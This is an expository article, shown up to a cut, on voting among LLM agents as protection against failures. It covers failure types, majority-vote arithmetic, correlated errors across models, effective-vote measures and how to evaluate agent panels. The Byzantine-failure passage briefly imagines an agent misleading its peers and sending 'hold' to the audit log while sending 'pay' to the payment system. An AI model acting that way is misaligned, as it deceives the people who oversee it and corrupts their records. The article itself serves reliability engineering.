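# Voting among AI agents as protection against agent failure

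## What a vote among agents is and which failures it can hide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task, often in several steps and with tools such as a search engine or a database. Agents make mistakes and sometimes stop working. To guard against this, a system can give several agents the same task and combine their answers by a vote, so that it can still answer correctly when some fail. A group of models or agents whose outputs are combined into a single result is an ensemble. The component that collects the answers and produces the final one is the aggregator, which may be a few lines of code or another language model.

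Suppose a company uses agents to check its suppliers' invoices. It ordered 40 chairs at €110 each, 38 arrived, and the supplier has billed the full €4,400. Five agents each receive the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and each answers "pay" or "hold" without seeing the others' results. The right answer is "hold". If four agents notice the missing chairs and one does not, the aggregator counts four votes to one and stops the payment. Engineers say the vote has masked a fault, since the result is right and nobody who uses it learns that one agent was wrong.

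When there are two possible answers, the aggregator can use a majority vote, which selects the answer that more than half of the agents return. If the company instead asks how much it owes, the agents may return several different amounts, none with a majority. A plurality vote then selects the most common amount.

### Three ways an agent can fail

An agent may crash or run past its time limit and return nothing. This is called a silent failure, and it is common in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In one part of the benchmark data, nearly half of the runs were ended by the harness (the software that runs the agents) rather than by an agent. A vote handles silent failures well if the aggregator has a deadline, because the missing ballot reveals the fault and the remaining agents can still decide the result.

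A wrong-answer failure is harder to see because the agent finishes normally and returns a plausible but incorrect answer, such as "pay" for the chairs that never came. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that deliver language models, separates "infrastructure correctness" from "semantic correctness" because the server can report success while the answer is worthless. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that such errors dominate and that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. Both works call these errors "silent" because they raise no alarm, so a reader who moves between sources has to check which sense of the word is meant. Voting is worthwhile here because disagreement among the agents may be the only visible sign of the mistake. The vote hides the error as long as the right votes outnumber the wrong ones.

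In a Byzantine failure, an agent behaves arbitrarily. It may tell different things to different agents, or mislead them on purpose. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and have traitors among them. In the invoice system, a Byzantine agent might tell one colleague that the missing chairs arrived late and another that a manager has approved the payment. It might also send "hold" to the program that keeps the audit log and "pay" to the program that releases the money. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses the word more broadly to include agents that follow the rules but answer incorrectly, partly because the other agents cannot tell an honest error from manipulation. The difference still matters when designing a vote, because a misleading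 agent that can talk to the others may affect several votes, while an honest mistake affects only one.

The three failures require different numbers of agents. The table gives the number that guarantees a correct result when at most *f* agents fail in the stated way and the rest answer correctly.

| Kind of failure | Agents needed | Failures that five agents can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | *f* + 1 | 4 |
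| Wrong answer | 2*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Byzantine, where the agents must agree by exchanging messages | 3*f* + 1 | 1 |

The last row follows from the 1982 result that, with spoken messages only, the loyal generals can reach agreement if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. That requirement doesn't apply when each agent sends a single vote to one trustworthy aggregator and communicates with no one else. A hostile agent can then only cast one bad vote, so 2*f* + 1 agents are enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a system built on repeated voting, uses this smaller number and treats model errors as "crash faults (incorrect but not adversarial)". The term is imprecise because a crashed agent casts no vote, but 2*f* + 1 is the right count for unintentional errors.

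Real runs mix these kinds of failure. If *s* agents stay silent and *w* answer wrongly, the right answer wins a majority of the votes received only if the total number of agents exceeds *s* + 2*w*. With five agents, the right answer wins by two votes to one if two are silent and one is wrong, but ties two to two if one is silent and two are wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, asked how the reliability of a jury's verdict depends on the jury's size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters decide independently between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. Engineers arrived at the same mathematics while working on faulty hardware. Von Neumann's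 *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were printed in 1956, proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk's *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962) worked out the scheme for computers that had to run where nobody could repair them, such as in space. Triple modular redundancy means building each module three times and passing on whatever at least two of the copies output.

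Machine learning took up the idea around 1990. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that combining several similar networks reduces the errors that remain after careful training, and they listed fault-tolerant computing among the paper's keywords. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) traces bagging and boosting, two standard ways of training many classifiers and pooling their outputs, directly to that work. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, brought the idea to language models and needed only one model. They had it write out its reasoning on the same question 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, then kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to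 74.4%. Those models and figures are long out of date, but the practice of sending one task to five copies of an agent comes directly from this method, which its inventors described as a kind of "self-ensemble".

### The arithmetic of a majority

Let each agent be right with probability *p*, and let its errors have nothing to do with the errors of the others. Three agents produce a correct majority in two ways. All three may be right, which has probability *p*³. Or exactly two may be right, which can happen in three ways, since any one of the three can be the odd one out, and each way has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The sum is

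*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Lyons and Vanderkulk derived this same expression for their triplicated modules. At *p* = 0.9 it comes to 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. For any odd number *N* of agents the reasoning is the same, with more cases to count:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), over all *k* greater than *N*/2,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *N* agents are right. With five agents at 90%, the cases of five, four and three right answers contribute 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, or 99.1% in total.

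| One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Adding two agents to an odd-sized group makes its majority vote more reliable if each agent's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, and less reliable if *p* is below one half. The two new agents can change the result only if the existing vote is decided by a single vote. They correct a wrong result if the right answer trails by one and both of them are right, and they overturn a right result if the right answer leads by one and both are wrong. The chance of a correction is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the chance of an overturn, so corrections are more likely when *p* is above one half.

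The gain also depends heavily on how accurate each agent is. With three agents, voting adds less than five points if each is right 60% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and at 99%, from 1% to about 0.03%, a more than thirtyfold reduction. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded in 1962 that redundancy can make a reliable system much more reliable but is of little use on a poor one. Making up for low individual accuracy takes many more voters. According to the tables in List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), 101 independent voters at 60% reach 97.9% accuracy, which is still lower than the accuracy of five voters at 90%.

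A vote among an even number of agents can tie. If one of the five invoice agents times out, the remaining four reach a clear majority for the right answer 94.8% of the time, tie 4.9% of the time and are wrong 0.4% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin flip raises accuracy to 97.2%, the same as with three agents, so the fourth vote does not improve accuracy. It becomes useful if the company sends tied invoices to a person.

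The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right, and an aggregator that reports only the winner discards it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this probability as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*), where *p* is each adviser's accuracy and *d* is the winning margin. Fourteen advisers at 70% are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after a split of eight to six. For the five invoice agents at 90%, a three-to-two result is right 90% of the time, no better than asking one agent, while a four-to-one result is right 99.9% of the time. Three-to-two splits would occur on about 8% of invoices but account for about 95% of the wrong decisions.

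### When there are more than two answers

Now suppose the company asks how much it owes, and each agent finds the correct amount, €4,180, only 40% of the time. If all the agents that err overlook the delivery record and return €4,400, that amount has 60% support and wins. If the errors are spread evenly over six amounts, each wrong amount has 10% support and the correct one leads with 40%.

The effect is smaller but still clear in a group of five. When all the wrong agents answer €4,400, the group is right 31.7% of the time, worse than one agent alone. When their errors are spread over six amounts, the correct answer, €4,180, wins outright 50.9% of the time, because two correct votes are enough if the other three all differ. Breaking ties at random raises that to just under 60%. A plurality vote succeeds whenever a majority of the agents is right, and sometimes when only a minority is, so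 *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls the right-or-wrong formula the pessimistic case for open-ended questions.

List and Goodin proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any one of the wrong options, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as independent voters are added. Their examples show that this chance depends heavily on the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the two wrong ones, the correct option wins outright only 41.0% of the time with eleven voters and needs about a thousand to pass 96%. If the chances are 35% for the correct option and 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% for the wrong ones, it wins 50.6% of the time with eleven voters and 97.4% with 101.

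In a vote among agents, the frequency of the most common mistake matters more than the total error rate. Five agents that misread invoices in different ways produce a more reliable vote than five somewhat more accurate agents that tend to make the same mistake. But a hostile agent can exploit scattered errors. If two honest agents return €4,180, a third returns €4,400 and a fourth €4,070, a hostile fifth agent can force a tie by returning €4,400.

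### What the arithmetic assumes

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Condorcet's original theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, decide independently, and choose exactly one of two options. Plurality voting allows more than two options, and differences in quality between agents are manageable. Four other conditions are worth checking before relying on the percentages above.

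For a vote to catch errors, the agents have to fail separately. Keeping them apart does not ensure this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never communicate can still err together if they share evidence or ways of thinking. All five invoice agents read the same delivery record, so if a warehouse clerk typed 40 instead of 38, they will all agree on the wrong answer. How often agents fail together for such reasons has to be measured.

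The agents also have to give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, and this must hold on each question, not just on average. If an agent is always right about nine invoices in ten and always wrong about the tenth, its accuracy is 90%, and a vote among five or five hundred copies of it is also 90% accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found something close to this in practice. They tested 13 open-weight models, with between 3 and 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies on five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. Going from two copies to thirty raised the accuracy of plurality voting by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the set, because extra votes made the winner converge on the model's most frequent answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, at least one of the thirty copies had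 the right answer 54.4% of the time, against 34.3% for a single copy, but the right answer lost the vote whenever more copies agreed on a wrong one.

Their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably limited the gains. Two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of copies rose from one to thirty. That fits the older result of Wang and colleagues, who suspected that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones reach different answers. The gain from voting therefore depends on how the agents work as well as how many there are.

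The aggregator must detect when two answers are the same. This is easy when the answers are "pay" or "hold". But "€4,180", "4180.00 EUR" and "the invoice less two chairs" are the same answer in three forms, and a program that compares text character by character will count them as three different answers. A wrong amount may then win because two agents happened to write it identically. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and noted that free text would need some measure of whether two responses agree. A fixed output format, such as a number with two decimals and no currency sign, solves much of the problem for invoices but helps little with a ten-page report.

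Finally, the aggregator itself has to work. Von Neumann observed that a system can be no more reliable than the last component that handles its output. By his formula, if the aggregator reverses the result of the vote one time in a hundred, the error rate of the five invoice agents rises from 0.86% to 1.84%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 1%.

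## Measuring how often the agents fail together

The majority formula holds only if the agents' errors are independent. Agents tend to fail on the same tasks, even when different companies trained their models. The usual measure of this tendency is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the actual ones. A second measure, the all-wrong rate, is the share of tasks on which every agent is wrong. Voting can't produce a right answer on those tasks, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate.

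### Why agents built separately fail on the same tasks

Engineers faced the problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for one specification and the programs vote on each output. They hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the mistakes are usually related even if the teams never communicate.

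Their model begins with all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. On a given input *x*, some share of these programs fails, and Eckhardt and Lee call this share θ(*x*). It is a measure of how difficult the input is. If a project picks two programs at random, each fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

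P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If errors were unrelated, the rate of failing together would equal the squared average. Added to that is the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The same reasoning applies to agents and tasks. Agents that rarely fail can still fail on the same few tasks, so a low error rate is not evidence that they fail independently.

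Suppose that on one invoice in ten the goods came in several deliveries. Each agent gets 80% of these invoices wrong and 2% of the others, so it errs on 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 2% = 9.8% of all invoices. If the agents' errors were unrelated, two agents would both be wrong on just under 1% of invoices. In this example, they are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.0004, or 6.4%.

To find the error rate of a vote, one applies the majority formula to the hard and the easy invoices separately and then averages the results. Applying it directly to the average error rate of 9.8% gives a far more optimistic answer:

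| Voters | Wrong results if errors were unrelated | Actual wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% |

Voting among three agents cuts the error rate on the easy invoices from 2% to 0.1%. On the hard ones it raises the error rate from 80% to 90%, because most agents get those wrong and the majority decides the vote. Using five voters helps little more on the easy invoices and makes the results on the hard ones even worse, and with nine voters the overall error rate is no lower than a single agent's.

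Eckhardt and Lee proved that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population of programs fails, plus half the share on which exactly half fails. If no input makes more than half of the population fail, voting cannot do worse on average than a single program, though it may help much less than expected. In one of their examples, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Voting among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. In another example, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added.

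Difficulty here means anything that makes many agents fail on the same task, such as an ambiguous delivery record or a gap in the training data that several models share. The statistical model also treats all agents as random picks from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to software versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, joint failures can in theory be rarer than if the versions failed independently.

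### From correlation to a number of votes

Nobody can observe θ directly, but it is easy to count how often two agents are wrong on the same task. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their error correlation is

*r* = (P(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two agents each misjudge 20 of 200 invoices and their errors are unrelated, the errors should overlap on about two invoices. If they overlap on 11 instead, *r* = (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. For agents from one population, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model, *r* equals the variance of difficulty divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In the example with the split deliveries, this is 0.62.

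The effective number of votes follows from the way an average behaves. Say *k* votes each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, while the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people in one household yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

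| Average error correlation | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents | 30 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number measures how redundant the votes are, so putting it into the majority formula does not give a correct accuracy. It also doesn't account for how accurate the agents are. Two agents that each err on 5% of tasks, with an error correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 2.6% of tasks, while two that each err on 20% with no correlation are both wrong on 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found this effect in practice when they trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activations of language models. With one type of classifier, pairing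 models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 effective votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Groups of five models averaged 1.96 effective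 votes, so going from five models to nine added only 0.22.

Kohli then estimated how accurate the vote would have been if the models had made the same kinds of errors independently. Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items on which people largely agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. A simulation drew nine independent votes at those rates, and the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 67.5% for the average model.

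The accuracy shortfall came from items on which the models failed together. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Equally accurate independent judges would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous votes. A company that pays every invoice all its agents approve would be relying on this kind of vote.

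Sorting the items by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap. This does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who count an item as hard if many models fail on it, because human disagreement is a poor guide to that. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the accuracy of the vote to 69.2%.

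Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items:

| Task | Effective votes | Vote | Best single model | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation, AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply, RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

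One good objection to these figures is that, in the first three sets, Kohli marked the models against the majority label. People split almost evenly on some items, so a model may count as wrong for siding with 48 people against 50. Such doubtful labels also inflate the correlation, because sensible models are all marked wrong on the same item. Of the 51 items that all nine models missed, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. But doubtful labels cannot fully explain the correlation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers.

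The other objection is that Kohli picked the best single model after seeing the models' scores on the same items. A company choosing one model in advance might pick a worse one, and the average model does lose to the vote on the first set. With 1,000 items, luck in the selection could easily account for a one-point difference, but it is unlikely to explain the 6.5 points by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the panel on SNLI.

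Larger panels have shown the same limit. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the three ChaosNLI tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. To address the objection about majority labels, they also compared the panel's mix of answers with the full mix of human answers. By that standard, the 32 models came as close to human opinion as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. The count therefore depends on whether the panel is judged against the majority label or the full mix of answers, but it is far below 32 either way.

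Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones.

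A vote can help even when the effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, much like Kohli's panels, yet their joint verdict was better than that of any single judge. Whether a vote beats its best member depends on how far that member is ahead of the rest. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best of ten three-model juries reached 89.61%, while the best single judge reached 89.55% with a third of the computation.

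### The tasks that every agent gets wrong

If all five invoice agents answer "pay" and the right answer is "hold", no way of counting votes can produce "hold". Neither can a program that sends each task to the most suitable agent. Chen (2026) uses this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to show that any method selecting one of the agents' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the all-wrong rate. Such a method can beat the best single agent by at most that agent's error rate minus β. An aggregator that writes its own answer is not bound by this limit, since it may find a solution that none of the agents proposed.

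It would be convenient to calculate β from the correlations between pairs of agents, but Chen shows with a small example that this is impossible. Here it is as two groups of three agents, A, B and C, each facing four tasks:

| Task | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each agent is wrong on two of the four tasks, and each pair is wrong together on one. All error rates are therefore 50% and all correlations are zero, so examining pairs can't distinguish the two groups. But β is zero in group 1 and 25% in group 2. If there are only two possible answers, the majority is right on one task in group 1 and on three in group 2. Group 1 has the higher ceiling but the worse vote, so the ceiling doesn't show how close a vote will come to it.

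Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best single model solved 83.6%, so even a perfect selector could have gained at most 11.2 percentage points over it.

All the models fail together about two and a half times as often as the pairwise correlations suggest. Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each problem, that the scores follow a bell curve and share a common component, and that a model fails when its score falls below a threshold. Fitted to the observed pairs, this calculation gives an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. A more flexible version that fits every pair of models separately gives 2.3%. The calculation is easy to get wrong. Chen first used the ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong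 results, 0.53, instead of the correlation between their hidden scores, 0.78, which made the real rate look 32 times as high as the prediction.

A likely reason for the remaining gap is a small core of problems that every model gets wrong. Suppose this core makes up a share π of all tasks, and on the rest each of *m* models fails independently with probability *a*. The all-wrong rate is then π + (1 − π)*a*^*m*. As *m* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches π, whereas the rate predicted under the bell-curve assumption keeps falling towards zero. Chen's data fit this account, because the bell-curve prediction is exact for two models and its shortfall grows steadily as models are added.

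However, these estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 17 events. The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for its ratio to the predicted rate is 1.7 to 3.4. The core may also contain problems with a faulty reference answer, which would count as failures of all 67 models. Evidence from programming is similar but even weaker, with 18 models all failing on 5 of 63 difficult problems, a rate of 7.9% with an interval of 2.6% to 17.6%.

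How often all the models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. When 52 models answered 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer freely, with five other models marking the answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). That rate rises to 24.1% if all the markers must accept an answer and falls to 3.8% if one is enough. Using 18 models instead of 52 also makes a shared failure somewhat more likely.

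Guessing explains much of the difference. If 18 models knew nothing and each picked one of four options at random, all of them would be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. Lucky guesses raise the ceiling on accuracy, but an aggregator cannot tell which guesses are right, so it mostly can't achieve the extra accuracy. A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor way to estimate β for agents that will write free answers.

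### When the wrong agents agree with each other

Error correlation measures only whether agents are wrong on the same tasks, but the outcome of a plurality vote also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this for over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

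When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. The comparison with random picking somewhat overstates what the models have in common, because question writers make some wrong options tempting and people fall for them too. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, especially among strong models, which make few other errors. The cause makes little difference to someone designing a vote. A group of top models will make fewer errors than a group of mediocre ones, but the vote will correct a smaller share of those errors.

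When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions without internet access. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

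The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points better than their average of 74.6%. It lost to the four strongest because the weaker ones outnumbered them. Gemini's lead was again known only in hindsight, but it is fairly solid, because Gemini was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models on the same questions.

Manrique and colleagues also looked at the questions that nearly all models missed. Some were about a resolution that the models had not been given, and one was about a court ruling too recent for their training data. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, which the models tended to avoid. One question had a misprint in an answer option. The missing document is the easiest of these problems to fix, but adding voters would not have fixed it.

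### Measuring a group of agents before relying on it

The figures above come from other people's models and tasks, and most of them concern single answers to short questions. A company that wants to know how much protection it gets from voting among its five invoice agents has to test them on its own invoices.

Measuring how often the agents fail together first requires a set of past invoices with known correct decisions. The mix should resemble the invoices that the agents will process, because a set with too few split deliveries would hide the errors that matter most. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized with about 200 to 300 items. Estimating the all-wrong rate requires more items because it depends on rare events.

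Each agent then processes every invoice separately, with the same tools and documents it will have in deployment. The results go into a table with one row per invoice and one column per agent, where 1 marks a wrong answer and 0 a right one. Keeping the answers as well makes it possible to check whether agents gave the same wrong answer. Timeouts and crashes need their own mark, because a missing vote does less harm than a wrong one.

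The company uses this table to calculate the error correlation for each of the ten pairs of agents, then takes the average and converts it into effective votes. An agent with no errors has no defined correlation, so the company must leave out its pairs and report them separately. To get a confidence interval, a program randomly draws as many rows as the table contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole rows keeps the agents' answers to each invoice together, which preserves the correlation between their errors.

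The all-wrong rate is the number of rows containing only 1s, divided by the total number of rows. Because such rows are rare, Chen recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions that also works when the count is zero. If at least one agent is right on each of 300 invoices, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The lower end of the interval limits the accuracy that can be expected of any selector. On MATH-500 it was 3.0%, so no selector could be expected to exceed 97.0%, or to beat the best model's 83.6% by more than 13.4 points. If the greatest possible gain is worth less than the cost of running the extra agents, the company can stop the evaluation there.

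Testing the agents on 300 different invoices gives stronger evidence of how often they fail than running them ten times on 30. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract hazard warnings from the official pages of nine chemicals, ten times each. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, and the three-model vote made one. When they treated every run as separate evidence, they estimated that the best model's failure rate was at most 3.6%. When they counted each chemical once, that limit rose to 33.5%. Nine chemicals were too few to show whether the vote or the best model was more reliable. Repeated runs show how much an agent's answers vary, but the confidence interval should depend on the number of different tasks.

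Someone should also read the invoices that all the agents got wrong. The reference decisions may contain an error, in which case the table needs correcting, or the agents may all have been missing the same document.

Once the system is running, most invoices will have no established right answer. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can find some shared errors without one. The company asks each agent about a statement and, separately, about its opposite, for example whether the supplier delivered everything on the bill and whether something is missing. An agent that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The share of invoices on which two agents both say yes to both questions is a lower limit on how often they accept the same false statement. The check misses cases where the agents get both questions wrong in a consistent way. In tests with 15 open-weight models, it caught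 between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted in their written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

Finally, the company compares the vote with a single agent, which it should choose using separate data. It can pick the agent with the fewest errors on one half of the invoices, then compare that agent with the vote on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same invoices would favour the single agent, because the chosen agent's low error count is partly luck. Repeating the comparison with the halves swapped uses all the data.

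A comparison between a single agent and a five-agent vote depends only on the invoices that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, over 300 test invoices, the vote corrects 12 of the single agent's errors but gets 6 invoices wrong that the single agent got right. The vote's accuracy is then two percentage points higher, but if the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. The company would need to test more invoices to justify paying for four extra agents.

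## Choosing the agents and the way their votes are counted

Once a company knows how often its agents fail together, it has to decide which of them to run and how to combine their answers. Researchers studied both decisions for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, long before language-model agents existed. Many of their results apply to agents, but the best-known theorem is about averages rather than votes, and some of the most successful methods need tasks with known answers.

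### Disagreement in averages and in votes

Suppose two agents forecast how many days a delivery will take. One answers 4, the other 8, and the delivery takes 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average of the two forecasts is 6, and its squared error is 1. The difference between these errors, 4, equals the agents' disagreement, measured as the forecasts' average squared distance from 6. Each forecast is 2 days away, and 2² = 4.

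Krogh and Vedelsby proved in the mid-1990s that this always works out. For forecasts *q*ᵢ with average *q̄*, and a true value *y*,

(*q̄* − *y*)² = average of (*q*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)².

To derive it, split each error into two parts, *q*ᵢ − *y* = (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*), and square it:

(*q*ᵢ − *y*)² = (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)² + 2(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)(*q̄* − *y*) + (*q̄* − *y*)².

Averaging over all the forecasts makes the middle term vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

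Disagreement cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the average squared error of the forecasts. But it can exceed the squared error of the best forecast. If the second agent had answered 10, the average would be 7, with a squared error of 4, while the agent that answered 4 has a squared error of 1.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the identity to several other measures of error. They warn that people often wrongly cite the original identity as the reason all ensembles work. The original requires squared error and an ordinary average, and voting uses neither.

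Brown and Kuncheva found the counterpart for majority votes between two options in 2010. Here disagreement means the share of agents that voted against the winner:

- If the vote is right, its error is the average error minus the disagreement.
- If the vote is wrong, its error is the average error plus the disagreement.

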